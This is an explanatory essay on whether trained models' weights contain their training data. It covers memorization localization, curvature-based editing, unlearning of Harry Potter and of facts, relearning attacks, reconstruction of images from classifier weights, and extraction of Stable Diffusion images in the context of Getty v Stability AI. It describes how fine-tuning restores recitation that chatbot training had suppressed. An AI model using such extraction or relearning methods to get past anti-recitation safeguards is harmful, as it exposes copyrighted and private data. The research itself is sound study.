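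A memorized passage is therefore only loosely localized in a model's weights. Some weights matter to it far more than others, many of them in the lower layers, and researchers can often find enough of these to disrupt the model's reproduction of the passage. But the same weights also help the model produce related passages and ordinary text, and none of these experiments recovered a passage from the selected weights without running the rest of the network. This is further evidence that the model does not store the passage as a readable file, but it is not evidence against the weights encoding the passage. How Llama 3.1 70B stores *Harry Potter* is unknown, because the largest models in these localization experiments had about a tenth as many weights.

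## Attempts to remove memorized text from the weights

Researchers can test whether memorized text is a separate part of a model by trying to remove it. The text is separate to the extent that it can be removed while the model keeps its other abilities. This is a more direct test than finding the weights that a recitation depends on, which does not show whether the text is separate.

A model that stops reciting a passage may still contain it. Removing the passage requires changing the weights, which output filters don't do. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) describes a method that also leaves the weights unchanged and instead corrects the model's internal states while it runs.

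### Loss curvature

A model's loss is its prediction error. A small change to the weights can raise the loss steeply or barely affect it, depending on the direction, meaning the combination of weight changes. Researchers call the steep directions sharply curved and the others flat. A memorized passage has some very sharp directions because a small change to the weights can spoil exact recall.

A model's loss on a memorized passage is unusually sensitive to changes along certain directions in the weights. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* that this pattern reverses when the sensitivity is averaged over many passages. The average is higher for directions that support shared abilities such as grammar, because almost every passage depends on them, while the directions used by each memorized passage matter little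 to other text.

Suppose each of 1,000 passages has a curvature of 100 in its own direction and a curvature of 1 in a direction they all share. Averaged over all the passages, the curvature is 100 ÷ 1,000 = 0.1 in each passage's own direction and still 1 in the shared direction. The sharpest directions for single passages are therefore the flattest overall, so deleting the flattest directions should stop recitation and do less harm to general abilities.

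An exact calculation would need a table with an entry for every pair of weights, which is far too large. The team used an approximation called K-FAC, which it calculated from about 20 million tokens of text. For each matrix (table) of weights in a feed-forward layer, K-FAC finds the main patterns in the inputs, v, and the output patterns to which the loss is most sensitive, u. One can then write the matrix as a sum of links between them:

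W = C₁₁u₁v₁ᵀ + C₁₂u₁v₂ᵀ + C₂₁u₂v₁ᵀ + …

Each C is the strength of one link. A link's estimated curvature is a measure of how strongly its input pattern occurs multiplied by a measure of how much its output pattern affects the loss. The team ranked the links by curvature, kept the highest until they made up 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest.

### Editing OLMo 2

Merullo and colleagues made this edit in three of the 32 layers of OLMo 2 7B, a model with public training data. They tested it on training passages that the model had recited exactly, 48 tokens at a time, and on famous quotations, where the model had to supply the last eight tokens. The table compares the results with those of two other methods. BalancedSubnet takes a list of passages to forget and learns which individual weights to switch off. Singular value decomposition (SVD) also splits a matrix into components,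 but ranks them by their size in the matrix, ignoring curvature.

| Method | Training passages still recited | Quotations still recited | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

BalancedSubnet was much less effective on the quotations, which were not on its list. The curvature edit needed no list, although the team used known memorized passages to choose which layers to edit. SVD did about as well as the curvature edit on this model, so the results only modestly support the theory about curvature. In a smaller model with one billion weights, the curvature edit had a clearer advantage on the quotations, leaving 27.7% of them, compared with 39.6% for SVD.

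The rise in perplexity shows that the edit also made ordinary prediction worse, by about a quarter of a bit per token. The damage was uneven (see the next table).

| Task | Performance kept after the curvature edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
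| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model followed the same reasoning as before and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Among facts, the edit reduced recall of the rarer kinds most. Accuracy on the names of companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic either relies on memorized sums or needs precise, specialized directions that few other tasks use, but they could not tell which.

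Recitation can therefore be partly separated from reasoning, but the division does not match the one between copied text and everything else. Memorized passages also differed from other text only in degree inside the network, with the flatter half of the components in one layer responding about 23% more strongly to them. The edit suppresses recitation in bulk, so it does not show that anyone could remove a single book.

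This also does not show that the text is gone. The edited model still reproduced 6.6 tokens of a memorized passage on average, and 13.3 when the researchers varied the position of the prompt. They write that they make "no claims about fully removing memories" and expect that further training could bring some back. *CurvDelta* (2026) confines further training or unlearning to low-curvature directions to protect a model's other abilities.

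The edit had fewer side effects on an image classifier that the team had trained with wrong labels on 10% of its pictures. The share of wrong labels it repeated fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and it gave the right label for two-thirds of the mislabeled pictures. Its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Removing the wrong labels may have done no harm because random labels are unrelated to anything else the classifier has learned.

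### Memorization sinks

Language models show a similar contrast. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small models on simple children's stories, 100 of which were repeated 128 times. In a second version, they attached random strings of tokens to the repeated stories. They tried to remove what the models had memorized by switching off the neurons responsible. Removing the ordinary stories damaged the models' general ability more than removing the random strings did.

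The team also proved that, in a simplified network, training favours solutions that store memorized text using the same features that support general ability. Training tends towards small weights, and reusing existing features requires less change than building separate ones. This would explain why the localization experiments rarely found neurons used for only one passage.

The obvious method is to let repeated text update only a reserved set of neurons and let all other text update the rest. Ghosal and colleagues tried this, and it failed for two reasons. The general neurons learned less because they weren't trained on the repeated text, which also contained useful information. They also came to depend on the reserved neurons during training, so deleting the reserved neurons harmed the model.

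Their alternative, memorization sinks, trains the shared neurons on every text but also gives each text its own combination of extra neurons, the sinks. In the small experiments, 70% of the feed-forward neurons were shared and 30% were sinks. A text's identification number determined which sinks were active, so every repetition used the same ones. In the shared neurons, training on other texts keeps overwriting the details of any one text. Those details build up in the sinks, which are active less often and so are overwritten less. After training, the developer deletes all the sinks.

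In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. The models predicted new stories about as well as models trained normally on the same repeated data. Some of the memorized information evidently remained in the shared neurons, and the team did not test whether anyone could still extract it. The method also needs to recognize repetitions. It worked well when 10% of them had wrong identification numbers but much less well at 50%, which could be a problem for web data full of near-copies.

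A developer who plans for it before training can therefore make memorized text a more separate part of a model. The experiment is not evidence that a model trained in the usual way has such a part.

### Making Llama 2 forget *Harry Potter*

Developers of existing models have to rely on unlearning, which usually means further training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Eldan and Russinovich of Microsoft tried to make the chat version of Llama 2 7B forget the *Harry Potter* books. Their final round of training took about one hour on a single graphics processor, while Meta had used 184,000 processor-hours to train the model.

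Simply punishing the model for predicting the books correctly does not work well. If Harry introduces himself with "my name is", the punishment teaches the model to avoid giving a name there, which is a lesson about English and not about the novels. Eldan and Russinovich instead estimated what a model that had never read the books would predict, in two ways:

- They trained a copy of the model further on the books and noted which tokens became more probable. They lowered the scores of those tokens in the original model's predictions.
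- They had GPT-4 list about 1,500 distinctive expressions with ordinary substitutes, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They put the substitutes into the text and recorded what the original model predicted next.

"Who's Harry Potter?" trained a language model to respond to text from the Harry Potter books with generic predictions. Asked to complete "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the new model wrote "a talking cat and a dragon". Its score for familiarity with the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while its results on standard tests dropped by at most about three percentage points. A few traces of the books remained. For example, the model still supplied "Mudblood" when completing a sentence about the insult for wizards with non-magical parents.

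Eldan and Russinovich acknowledged that their prompts might miss hidden knowledge and released the model for others to test. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, found that the model answered *Harry Potter* trivia about as well as the original. For easy questions, they could also read the correct answer from its internal states as accurately as from the original's. The training had mostly changed how the model continued stories. These tests measured knowledge of the plot and characters, so they don't show whether the model retained Rowling's wording.

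Lynch and colleagues also trained the model on 8,000 sentences from the books, about a tenth of the series, and its familiarity score returned almost to that of the original. This result is hard to interpret because the sentences contain names and events that the model was supposed to have forgotten. If the retraining data could have supplied the information, its recovery does not suggest that it was still in the weights.

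### Retraining on different facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test around this condition. They define removal strictly. If unlearning has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the weights should be no different, apart from random variation in training, from those the same process would have produced had the year been 1949.

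To approximate this, they chose facts for which knowing some doesn't help in guessing the others, such as the years of unrelated events. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them, retrained it on four-fifths, and tested it on the remaining fifth. Retraining can undo a general tendency to withhold such answers, but it should not teach the model the year of an event absent from the retraining data.

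On facts learned in its original training, the retrained model reached at least 88% of the accuracy of a model retrained the same way without unlearning. This held for all three unlearning methods when they did little damage to other knowledge. The questions were multiple choice, so guessing accounts for part of the score, but it does not explain a recovery this complete.

Deeb and Roger also checked whether the model could have learned the answers from the retraining. They took a model that had not been trained on a set of invented birthdays, trained it on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. It got at most 31.2% right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This check is harder to do for historical events, because nearly every language model has been trained on text about them.

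In another experiment, the researchers taught a model invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers. They then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half, so that the weights that had learned the birthdays stayed unchanged. Accuracy on these birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, but rose to 83% after retraining on other birthdays. Unlearning can therefore make information seem to be gone when the weights still encode it.

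Failed recovery is harder to interpret. When Deeb and Roger added birthdays by further training the whole model, two of the three unlearning methods left recovery below 35%, little better than guessing. Those methods may have removed the birthdays, or may have hidden each one in a different way that retraining on the others could not undo.

A test can also make a model seem to recover knowledge it never had. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, trained Phi-1.5 on multiple-choice questions about some invented authors and tested it on questions about others. Phi-1.5 came out before these authors were invented, so it had no knowledge of them to recover, yet its score on the held-out questions rose significantly. The questions evidently shared patterns that helped it choose the right option.

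Optimized prompts, like the one that produced Jalen Brunson's remark, can also supply the answers themselves. Feng and colleagues estimate that a 100-token prompt can carry about 1,500 bits, enough to specify the answers that one such prompt had supposedly recovered. Recovering a long, distinctive text is much better evidence that information remains in the weights than a higher multiple-choice score is.

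*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) tests whether a model can recover unlearned text after retraining on data that gives no direct information about the answers. Yoon, Hong and colleagues describe the experiment in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026). A model unlearned a passage from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* and was then trained on general descriptions of the characters. It reproduced the passage, although the descriptions did not contain it.

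Yoon and colleagues found that retraining can restore unlearned material even when the retraining text is about a different subject. In one *Harry Potter* test, "Lorem ipsum" filler restored the original model's answers about as well as text about the books did. In another test, a model had unlearned the names of invented authors. Retraining it on identically worded questions about different authors restored more of the names than retraining it on other facts about the same authors. Rewording the material in many ways before unlearning reduced this effect, but that could mean the material was removed more thoroughly or only hidden better.

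In very small networks, researchers can check the weights directly. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained two-layer networks to recognize several logical rules, each encoded in a visible pattern of weights. They used two common methods to erase one rule. The networks stopped recognizing that rule, but its pattern was almost unchanged. Training on only the other rules restored the networks' ability to recognize it in 46% of runs with one method and 83% with the other, mainly by reversing the changes that the erasure had made.

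A third method was to train a new network to imitate the old one, using only data without the unwanted rule. The new network's weights did not resemble the old pattern, and training it on the other rules never restored the missing one. This is the clearest case of removal, but the method replaces the old weights instead of editing them, and the result comes from networks much simpler than a language model.

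### Recall restored by fine-tuning

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports a similar recovery for whole books, in chatbots whose developers had trained them not to recite memorized text. Fine-tuning the chatbots (training them further on a small, specialized dataset) on Haruki Murakami's novels made them reproduce passages from books by many other authors. For *The Handmaid's Tale*, fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories produced almost no long matches with the book.

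Woolf's novels cannot have supplied the text of *The Handmaid's Tale*, because she died decades before Margaret Atwood wrote it. Cooper's objection that the summaries in the prompts supplied some of the words still applies to the study's coverage figures. But it does not explain why training on machine-written stories had so little effect, since the task was the same. Training on real novels may make a model better at guessing short literary phrases, but that cannot explain passages of several hundred words, which must have been encoded in the weights before the fine-tuning began.

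The study also compared the weights Meta released for Llama 3.1 405B from before and after chatbot training. The earlier version reproduced most of the tested books' text, while the chatbot version reproduced very little. Fine-tuning the chatbot version on Murakami's writing restored much of the missing text. This supports the idea that chatbot training hides memorized text but does not erase it, which Nasr and colleagues had inferred from ChatGPT without access to its weights.

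## Recovering training data from the weights alone

Extracting text from a language model usually takes a prompt, which often contains part of the text. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) calculated recognizable training pictures from the weights of some small image classifiers, without any prompt. These networks take in a picture and output a single number, so no prompt could have made them output a picture.

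### The gradient-sum equation

A network that sorts pictures into animals and vehicles might give a positive output for one class and a negative output for the other, with zero as the decision boundary. Training changes its weights in many small steps, and each step adds a multiple of every training picture's gradient. A picture's gradient lists how much the output for that picture would change if each weight changed slightly. The trained weights are therefore the starting weights plus a long sum of multiples of gradients.

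Once the network classifies every training picture correctly, the pictures far from the boundary soon stop mattering, because their error shrinks exponentially with distance. The later steps come almost entirely from the pictures closest to the boundary. Two earlier teams had proved that if such training continues indefinitely, the weights of certain networks approach a state in which, apart from their overall scale, they satisfy this equation:

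θ = λ₁y₁∇Φ(θ; x₁) + λ₂y₂∇Φ(θ; x₂) + … + λₙyₙ∇Φ(θ; xₙ)

- θ is the list of all the network's weights.
- x₁ to xₙ are the n training pictures, each a list of pixel values.
- y is a picture's label, +1 for one class and −1 for the other.
- Φ(θ; x) is the network's output for picture x, and ∇Φ(θ; x) is that picture's gradient.
- λ is a picture's coefficient, which is never negative. It is zero for every picture except those closest to the boundary, which researchers describe as "on the margin".

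In the first layer, the gradient for the weights leading into a neuron is the training picture multiplied by a number, which is zero if the neuron does not respond to the picture. Under the equation, each neuron's incoming weights are therefore a mixture of training pictures, and a layer of 1,000 neurons holds 1,000 mixtures in different proportions.

Someone who has the weights can try to solve the equation for the unknown pictures and coefficients. There is one equation per weight. In the photograph experiment below, the network had about 4.1 million weights, while its 500 training pictures contained about 1.5 million pixel values. Having more equations than unknowns makes recovery plausible but doesn't guarantee a unique solution.

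Haim and colleagues started with 1,000 pictures of random noise, half assigned to each class. A program calculated their gradients, added them up using trial coefficients and measured how far the sum was from the real weights:

error = ‖θ − Σ λᵢyᵢ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)‖²

It then adjusted the pixels and coefficients slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this 100,000 times without changing the weights. Two penalties discouraged negative coefficients and pixel values outside the normal range. Some of the noise turned into training pictures, and some remained noise.

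### Digits and photographs

The team tested two networks, each with two layers of 1,000 neurons before the output. One had learned to tell odd from even digits using 500 handwritten examples from the MNIST dataset. The other had learned to tell animals from vehicles using 500 photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, from the CIFAR-10 dataset. After a million passes through the data, both networks classified all their training images correctly. They also classified 88.0% of new digits and 77.6% of new photographs correctly.

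A hundred runs with different settings produced 100,000 candidates per network. The 45 best for each are slightly noisy but very similar to particular training pictures. The researchers measured similarity with SSIM, which is 1 for identical pictures, and treated anything above 0.4 as a good reconstruction. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues, 2023) later reported 40 good reconstructions out of 500 training pictures for a similar animal-and-vehicle network.

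Almost none of the recovered pictures can be seen by looking at the weights directly. When the team displayed each first-layer neuron's incoming weights as a picture, no more than three or four out of 1,000 resembled a training picture. The other recovered pictures appeared only when the program separated the mixtures.

One weakness is that the researchers used the real training pictures to pick the best of 100,000 candidates, some of which might match by chance. But they searched for matches to every training picture, and the good matches were for pictures on or near the margin, as the equation predicts. There is no obvious reason why chance matches would be concentrated there.

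*Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (Oz, Yehudai and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to select good reconstructions without access to the original images. Good reconstructions from different runs tend to resemble one another, so the team grouped 25,000 candidate reconstructions by similarity and averaged each of the 45 largest groups. Many of these averages resembled training images.

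### More classes, larger pictures and other training methods

Buzaglo and colleagues extended the method to ten classes. From a network trained on 500 photographs, they obtained 101 good reconstructions, compared with 40 from a two-class network. A network with more classes has more boundaries between them, so more of the training photographs lie close to a boundary.

Buzaglo's team also removed the need for special starting conditions. Haim's team had started the first layer with extremely small weights, and reconstructions were worse without this. Buzaglo's team instead used weight decay, a common technique that penalizes large weights. When training settles, the penalty's pull towards zero exactly balances the pull of the training examples, so the weights equal a weighted sum of gradients. This relationship holds for many measures of error, and it let the team recover pictures from a small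 convolutional network, a type designed for images, on which the original method had failed.

The number of training pictures still severely limited recovery. With ten pictures, a network with 50 neurons per layer or slightly more was enough to recover them all. With 500 pictures and two classes, the team recovered at most 8%, even from the largest networks in that comparison. They recovered some pictures from a network trained on 5,000, but at lower quality. *ImpMIA* (2025) describes all such attacks as limited to a few thousand examples and mostly to simple networks.

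Oz and colleagues worked with larger pictures, 224 pixels square, and with large pretrained models such as OpenAI's CLIP. These models convert a picture into a list of 768 numbers, and the team trained a small classifier on the lists for 100 pictures of food or wildlife. They recovered some of the lists from the classifier's weights and then searched for pictures that would produce them. The results often showed the right kind of dish or animal and visibly resembled the originals. The experiment recovered only data used to train the small classifier, not any of the pictures used to train the large models.

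The training algorithm also affects how well the training data can be reconstructed. Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*, adapted the equation to two other algorithms, Adam and Muon, and trained networks on 500 pictures with each. The table shows the average SSIM of the 30 best reconstructions.

| Training algorithm | Digits | Photographs, two classes | Photographs, ten classes |
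|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 0.431 | 0.551 | 0.534 |
| Gradient descent | 0.346 | 0.229 | 0.383 |
| Adam | 0.249 | 0.138 | 0.207 |

Training time explained part of Muon's lead. When the researchers used 100 photographs and trained all the networks to a very low error, gradient descent scored 0.623, Muon 0.698 and Adam 0.149. In an idealized version of Adam, the corresponding condition depends only on which weights are largest and on their signs. It provides at most about one equation for each picture on the margin, against thousands of unknown pixel values. Habani and colleagues caution that this does not guarantee privacy, since another kind of attack might succeed.

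### Other data that fits the same weights

Even with plenty of equations, different sets of pictures can produce the same weights. *Data Reconstruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. In a two-layer network whose neurons only add and multiply by constants, every equation depends on the same weighted sum of the training examples, so the weights reveal only that sum, not the individual examples. If each neuron squares its input, the weights still determine only a combined statistic. If each neuron cubes its input or uses a higher power, the weights almost always determine the examples on the margin exactly, provided that the network is wide enough and the examples meet some technical conditions. This proof doesn't cover the kind of neuron used in the picture experiments.

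For that kind, Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Prior, No Leakage* that if a two-layer network's training data leaves some direction of variation unused, infinitely many false datasets fit the weights perfectly, some arbitrarily far from the real one. One can often build a false dataset by replacing a training picture with a brighter and a darker version that average out to the original. The equation still holds if the same neurons respond to both versions and the network classifies both the same way. One can also merge two similar pictures into one.

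The team then added a constant to every pixel value before training, so that an attacker would not know the normal range. After a small shift, the reconstructions showed only vague traces of a few training pictures, and after a large one the method failed entirely. The original attack therefore succeeded only because the attacker knew roughly what values pixels can take.

This qualifies the result, but the details that distinguish one training picture from another still had to come from the weights. The normal pixel range is the same for every photograph, so it contains no information about a particular truck or frog. In Cowen's toothpick example, by contrast, the measuring instructions supplied all the information.

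Refael and colleagues also argue that more thorough training makes reconstruction harder, because the false datasets can then lie further from the real one. Haim's and Oz's teams, however, both found that longer training gave better reconstructions. Refael's proof shows that these false datasets exist, but a search that starts within the normal pixel range may seldom reach them.

An attacker with more information can do better. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker also has the weights from before training and knows the overall scale of the data. For a simple network in which only the last layer learns, the paper proves that if the layer is wide enough, the best solution is very likely to contain an approximate copy of every training example. The proof assumes that the attacker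 finds the best solution, which no practical search can guarantee.

### Selecting text that fits the weights

The search is harder with text because a program can't change a word by a small amount. With an image, it can make a pixel slightly brighter and check whether the error falls. Another approach is to start with real candidates and test which ones fit the weights. *ImpMIA* does this for images, using the gradient-sum equation to identify which pictures in a pool were in the training data.

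*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to text. Its method, SELECT, needs the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. It looks for the data used in fine-tuning, not the far larger collection used to train the original model.

The difference between the two sets of weights is the direction in which fine-tuning moved the model. SELECT calculates a gradient for each text in a public pool, using only the model's last layer to save time. It then picks texts one by one so that their combined gradient points as closely as possible in that direction. Picking the texts that individually match best works badly because they tend to be near-duplicates.

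In the main test, the researchers fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 355 million weights on 10,000 texts to sort them into categories. They used SELECT to choose 1,000 passages from a pool of 10,000 Wikipedia passages that contained none of those texts, and the fine-tuned model labelled them. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the selection. The table gives the accuracy of this newly trained copy.

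| Task | 1,000 random passages | 1,000 selected passages | Real fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopedia categories (DBPedia) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative (IMDB) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

The same model also labeled the random passages, so the improvement came from the selection. In another test, on a 3-billion-weight Llama model fine-tuned on web documents, selection lowered perplexity from 3.3 to 2.3, compared with 2.0 for the real data.

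These passages are good substitutes for the training data, but not copies of it. The AG News selection scored 1.07 on a measure of the distance between two sets of texts, where lower means closer, barely better than the 1.11 for random passages. In a separate check, a set of only real training examples scored 0.685. The weights contained information about what kind of text would have a similar effect, which is closer to statistical influence than to a stored copy.

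The researchers also mixed the real fine-tuning data into the pool. As its share of the pool rose from about 10% to 90%, the selection became more accurate and more similar to the real data. They suggest that an attacker may be able to find leaked training data this way. But a larger share of real data would improve a random selection too, so the trend alone is weak evidence that SELECT can tell real examples from similar ones.

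### From small classifiers to frontier models

The weights in the picture experiments contained training pictures in the second sense of "contain", because they encoded pictures that a decoder could recover without the user supplying any part of them. This refutes the claim that training leaves only broad patterns in the weights. It also weakens any argument based only on a model's outputs, since these classifiers encode pictures that they cannot output. But the recovered pictures were a minority of the training data in all but the smallest experiments, and they were not stored in the weights as readable files.

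Large language models don't meet most of the conditions behind the equation. The proof requires a network whose output grows by a fixed power when all its weights are scaled up together. Transformers don't have this property, partly because they use residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Reconstruction may still be possible without it, because Haim and colleagues recovered good pictures from one network that also lacked it. A more basic problem is that the proof requires the network to get every training example right. A language model cannot predict every next token in trillions of tokens of text, and developers stop training long before it settles into the final state that the equation describes. Developers have also usually trained language models with Adam or a close variant, and Adam was the algorithm for which reconstruction worked worst.

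Llama 3.1 70B also has far more unknowns than equations. Again assuming 15 trillion training tokens, it has over 200 unknown tokens for every weight, whereas the photograph classifier had nearly three weights for every unknown pixel value. Shen and colleagues note that recovery is generally impossible when the unknowns outnumber the equations. This rules out solving for the whole dataset, but a heavily repeated book could still be recoverable, as *Harry Potter* was with a short prompt.

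Fine-tuned models are a more promising target, because the fine-tuning data is often small and the original weights are often public. Even with these models, SELECT could only choose among existing texts. The evidence that large language models encode particular books still comes from running them on prompts.

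## Stable Diffusion: extracted images and the London judgment in Getty Images v Stability AI

Image generators can output training images, unlike the small classifiers in the picture experiments, which encoded such images but could not output them. In 2023, researchers recovered near-copies of about a hundred training images from Stable Diffusion, which the British company Stability AI helped develop. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), however, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court found that the model's weights stored none of the photographs at issue. The two findings are compatible because the researchers had searched among the most heavily duplicated images, and the picture agency Getty Images did not argue that the weights contained copies of its works.

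### From noise to a picture

A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise. During training, a program mixes random noise into a training picture:

noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise

The number a runs from 1, which leaves the picture clean, to 0, which leaves only noise. The network estimates the noise, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the estimate and the noise the program added. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and applies the network many times, removing some noise at each step, while a text prompt steers the result towards a subject. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture, and a separate network, called an autoencoder, converts the result to pixels at the end.

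Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt normally gives a different picture each time. If it gives almost the same picture from many different samples of noise, the model has probably memorized that picture.

### Near-copies of training images

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) used this idea to search for memorized images in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The model has 890 million weights, and its developers trained it on 160 million captioned images from the web.

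The team focused on duplicated images because models are far more likely to memorize them. Each image has 786,432 colour values (512 × 512 pixels in three colours), so comparing every pair directly would have taken far too long. Instead, they used OpenAI's CLIP to reduce each image to 512 numbers, and counted two images as near-duplicates if their numbers were very similar. They then used the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images as prompts and generated 500 pictures from each caption, 175 million in all.

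A program then looked for groups of at least ten nearly identical pictures among the 500 for each prompt. Many pictures at first seemed alike only because they shared a grey background, so the program divided each into 16 tiles and judged how similar two pictures were by the pair of tiles that differed most.

Finally, the researchers compared the flagged pictures with the training images. They measured the typical difference between two pictures' colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, where d is the number of values:

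distance = √(Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² ÷ d)

A distance of 0.15 or less counted as a match. For comparison, saving a picture as a JPEG at quality level 50 changes it by about 0.02. The test found 94 matches, and inspecting the top 1,000 candidates by eye added 13 near-copies that had failed the test, some only narrowly. These add up to 107, but the paper gives the total as 109.

The prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", for example, produced an almost exact copy of her Wikipedia profile photograph, at a distance of 0.031. The details of the photograph must have come from the weights, because the prompt is only 15 characters long, or 120 bits at eight bits per character, which is far too little to specify a photograph. General knowledge of what a person looks like does not explain such a close match either. When the researchers asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, they got a recognizable picture that was more than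 0.3 away from every training image, and they did not count it as a copy.

Most of the extracted images (58%) were photographs of a recognizable person. Another 17% showed products for sale, and 14% were logos or posters. About a third came with an explicit notice restricting their use.

Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. That figure partly reflects how the team chose its prompts, so it does not establish a minimum for extraction. Even within this favourable selection, the researchers recovered only about 0.03% of the images they tried. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that such attacks also depend on outside help such as captions or access to the training set. Someone without that help would find extraction harder, but a caption identifies the picture without supplying its pixels.

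In another experiment, Nasr and colleagues trained 16 small diffusion models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and generated about a million pictures from random noise, without captions. An ordinary distance threshold was useless because nearly all the close matches were blue skies or green landscapes. The team therefore counted a picture as extracted only if one training image was abnormally close to it compared with the 50 nearest training images. By this stricter test, the models reproduced 1,280 different training images, about 2.5% of the dataset.

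The amount of memorization also varied between large models. The researchers extracted 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated training images from Imagen, a Google model with two billion weights. They describe this as a much higher rate than Stable Diffusion's, but the comparison is unfair because the Stable Diffusion test went much further down the list of duplicated images. Their test on outliers, images unlike anything else in the training data, is better evidence of a difference. They extracted three of the 500 most unusual images from Imagen and none of the 10,000 most unusual from Stable Diffusion. Each of the three appeared only once in Imagen's training data, so an image model can memorize a picture without seeing duplicates of it.

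Removing duplicates from the training data does not entirely prevent extraction. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, extracted images from newer systems, including Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney v4, with a method that needs far less computation. Some of the outputs were what Webster calls template verbatims, which reproduce most of a training image but not all of it. These appeared even in systems whose developers had removed duplicates. An automatic search can easily miss them because it has to find the original image and mask the parts that differ.

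Nasr and colleagues do not conclude that image models "contain" their training data, and note that lawyers and technical researchers still disagree about that. Stable Diffusion 1.4 did contain the Lotz photograph in the sense that it held an encoding from which a decoder could recover the photograph, and that decoder was the ordinary procedure for generating an image.

### About 21 bytes per image

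The size of the weights file was part of Stability's defence in London. The company's technical expert, Professor Brox, compared it with LAION-5B, a collection of web images used in training that takes up about 220 terabytes when downloaded. The weights of versions 1.1 to 1.4 fit into a 3.44-gigabyte file, about 64,000 times smaller. Brox concluded that it was "impossible to store all training images in the weights".

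The argument also works with the much smaller training set that Nasr and colleagues describe:

3.44 billion bytes ÷ 160 million images = 21.5 bytes per image

An average of 21.5 bytes per image is enough for a short caption, but an uncompressed image of the size Stable Diffusion generates takes up 786,432 bytes. Images on the web are compressed, so the average file size in LAION-5B is a fairer comparison. That average is about 44 kilobytes if the collection has about five billion images, as its name suggests. At that size, 160 million images would take up 7 terabytes, roughly 2,000 times the size of the weights file.

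The weights therefore cannot hold more than a tiny fraction of the training images in close to their original detail. But 107 images of 44 kilobytes each would need only 4.7 megabytes, or 0.14% of the file. As with novels in a language model, the average does not show whether a particular picture is in the weights. The limit is also looser than it looks, because a model that already encodes what faces and buildings look like needs fewer bytes to specify a particular photograph.

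### General patterns and single images

Brox and Professor Farid, Getty's expert, agreed on an introduction to the technology for the court. Their introduction helps explain why a diffusion model usually learns general patterns before it memorizes individual images.

Each training step adjusts the weights to reduce the model's error on a small batch of images. Features that many images share, such as the shape of a face, change the weights in a consistent direction from step to step, so they are learned quickly. The details of a single photograph have less effect because the other images in the batch also change the weights, and a photograph without duplicates is used only once per pass through the dataset. Its details therefore accumulate only if it is repeated many times in training. The experts attributed such repetition to duplicates in the data and too many passes through the same data.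 They added that memorization is more likely for outliers, whose patterns the network cannot easily represent together with those of other images.

Measurements on the small CIFAR-10 models fit this account. At several stages of training, Nasr and colleagues tested how well they could tell training images from others. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, they identified about 7% of the training images with the models that made the worst pictures and nearly all of them with the models that made the best. The traces of individual images became clearer as the models improved. But the team could recover only about 2.5% of the images from similar models, so most of these traces were too faint for extraction.

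Both experts accepted that a network can memorize individual images in its weights while also learning general patterns. They told the court that it can use most of its weights for the patterns and some for the images. This division is a simplification for a judge, not the result of an experiment to locate memorized images in the weights. In language models, such experiments found that the weights a memorized passage depends on are usually used for other text too, so image models may not have a clean division either.

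### Getty's remaining copyright claim

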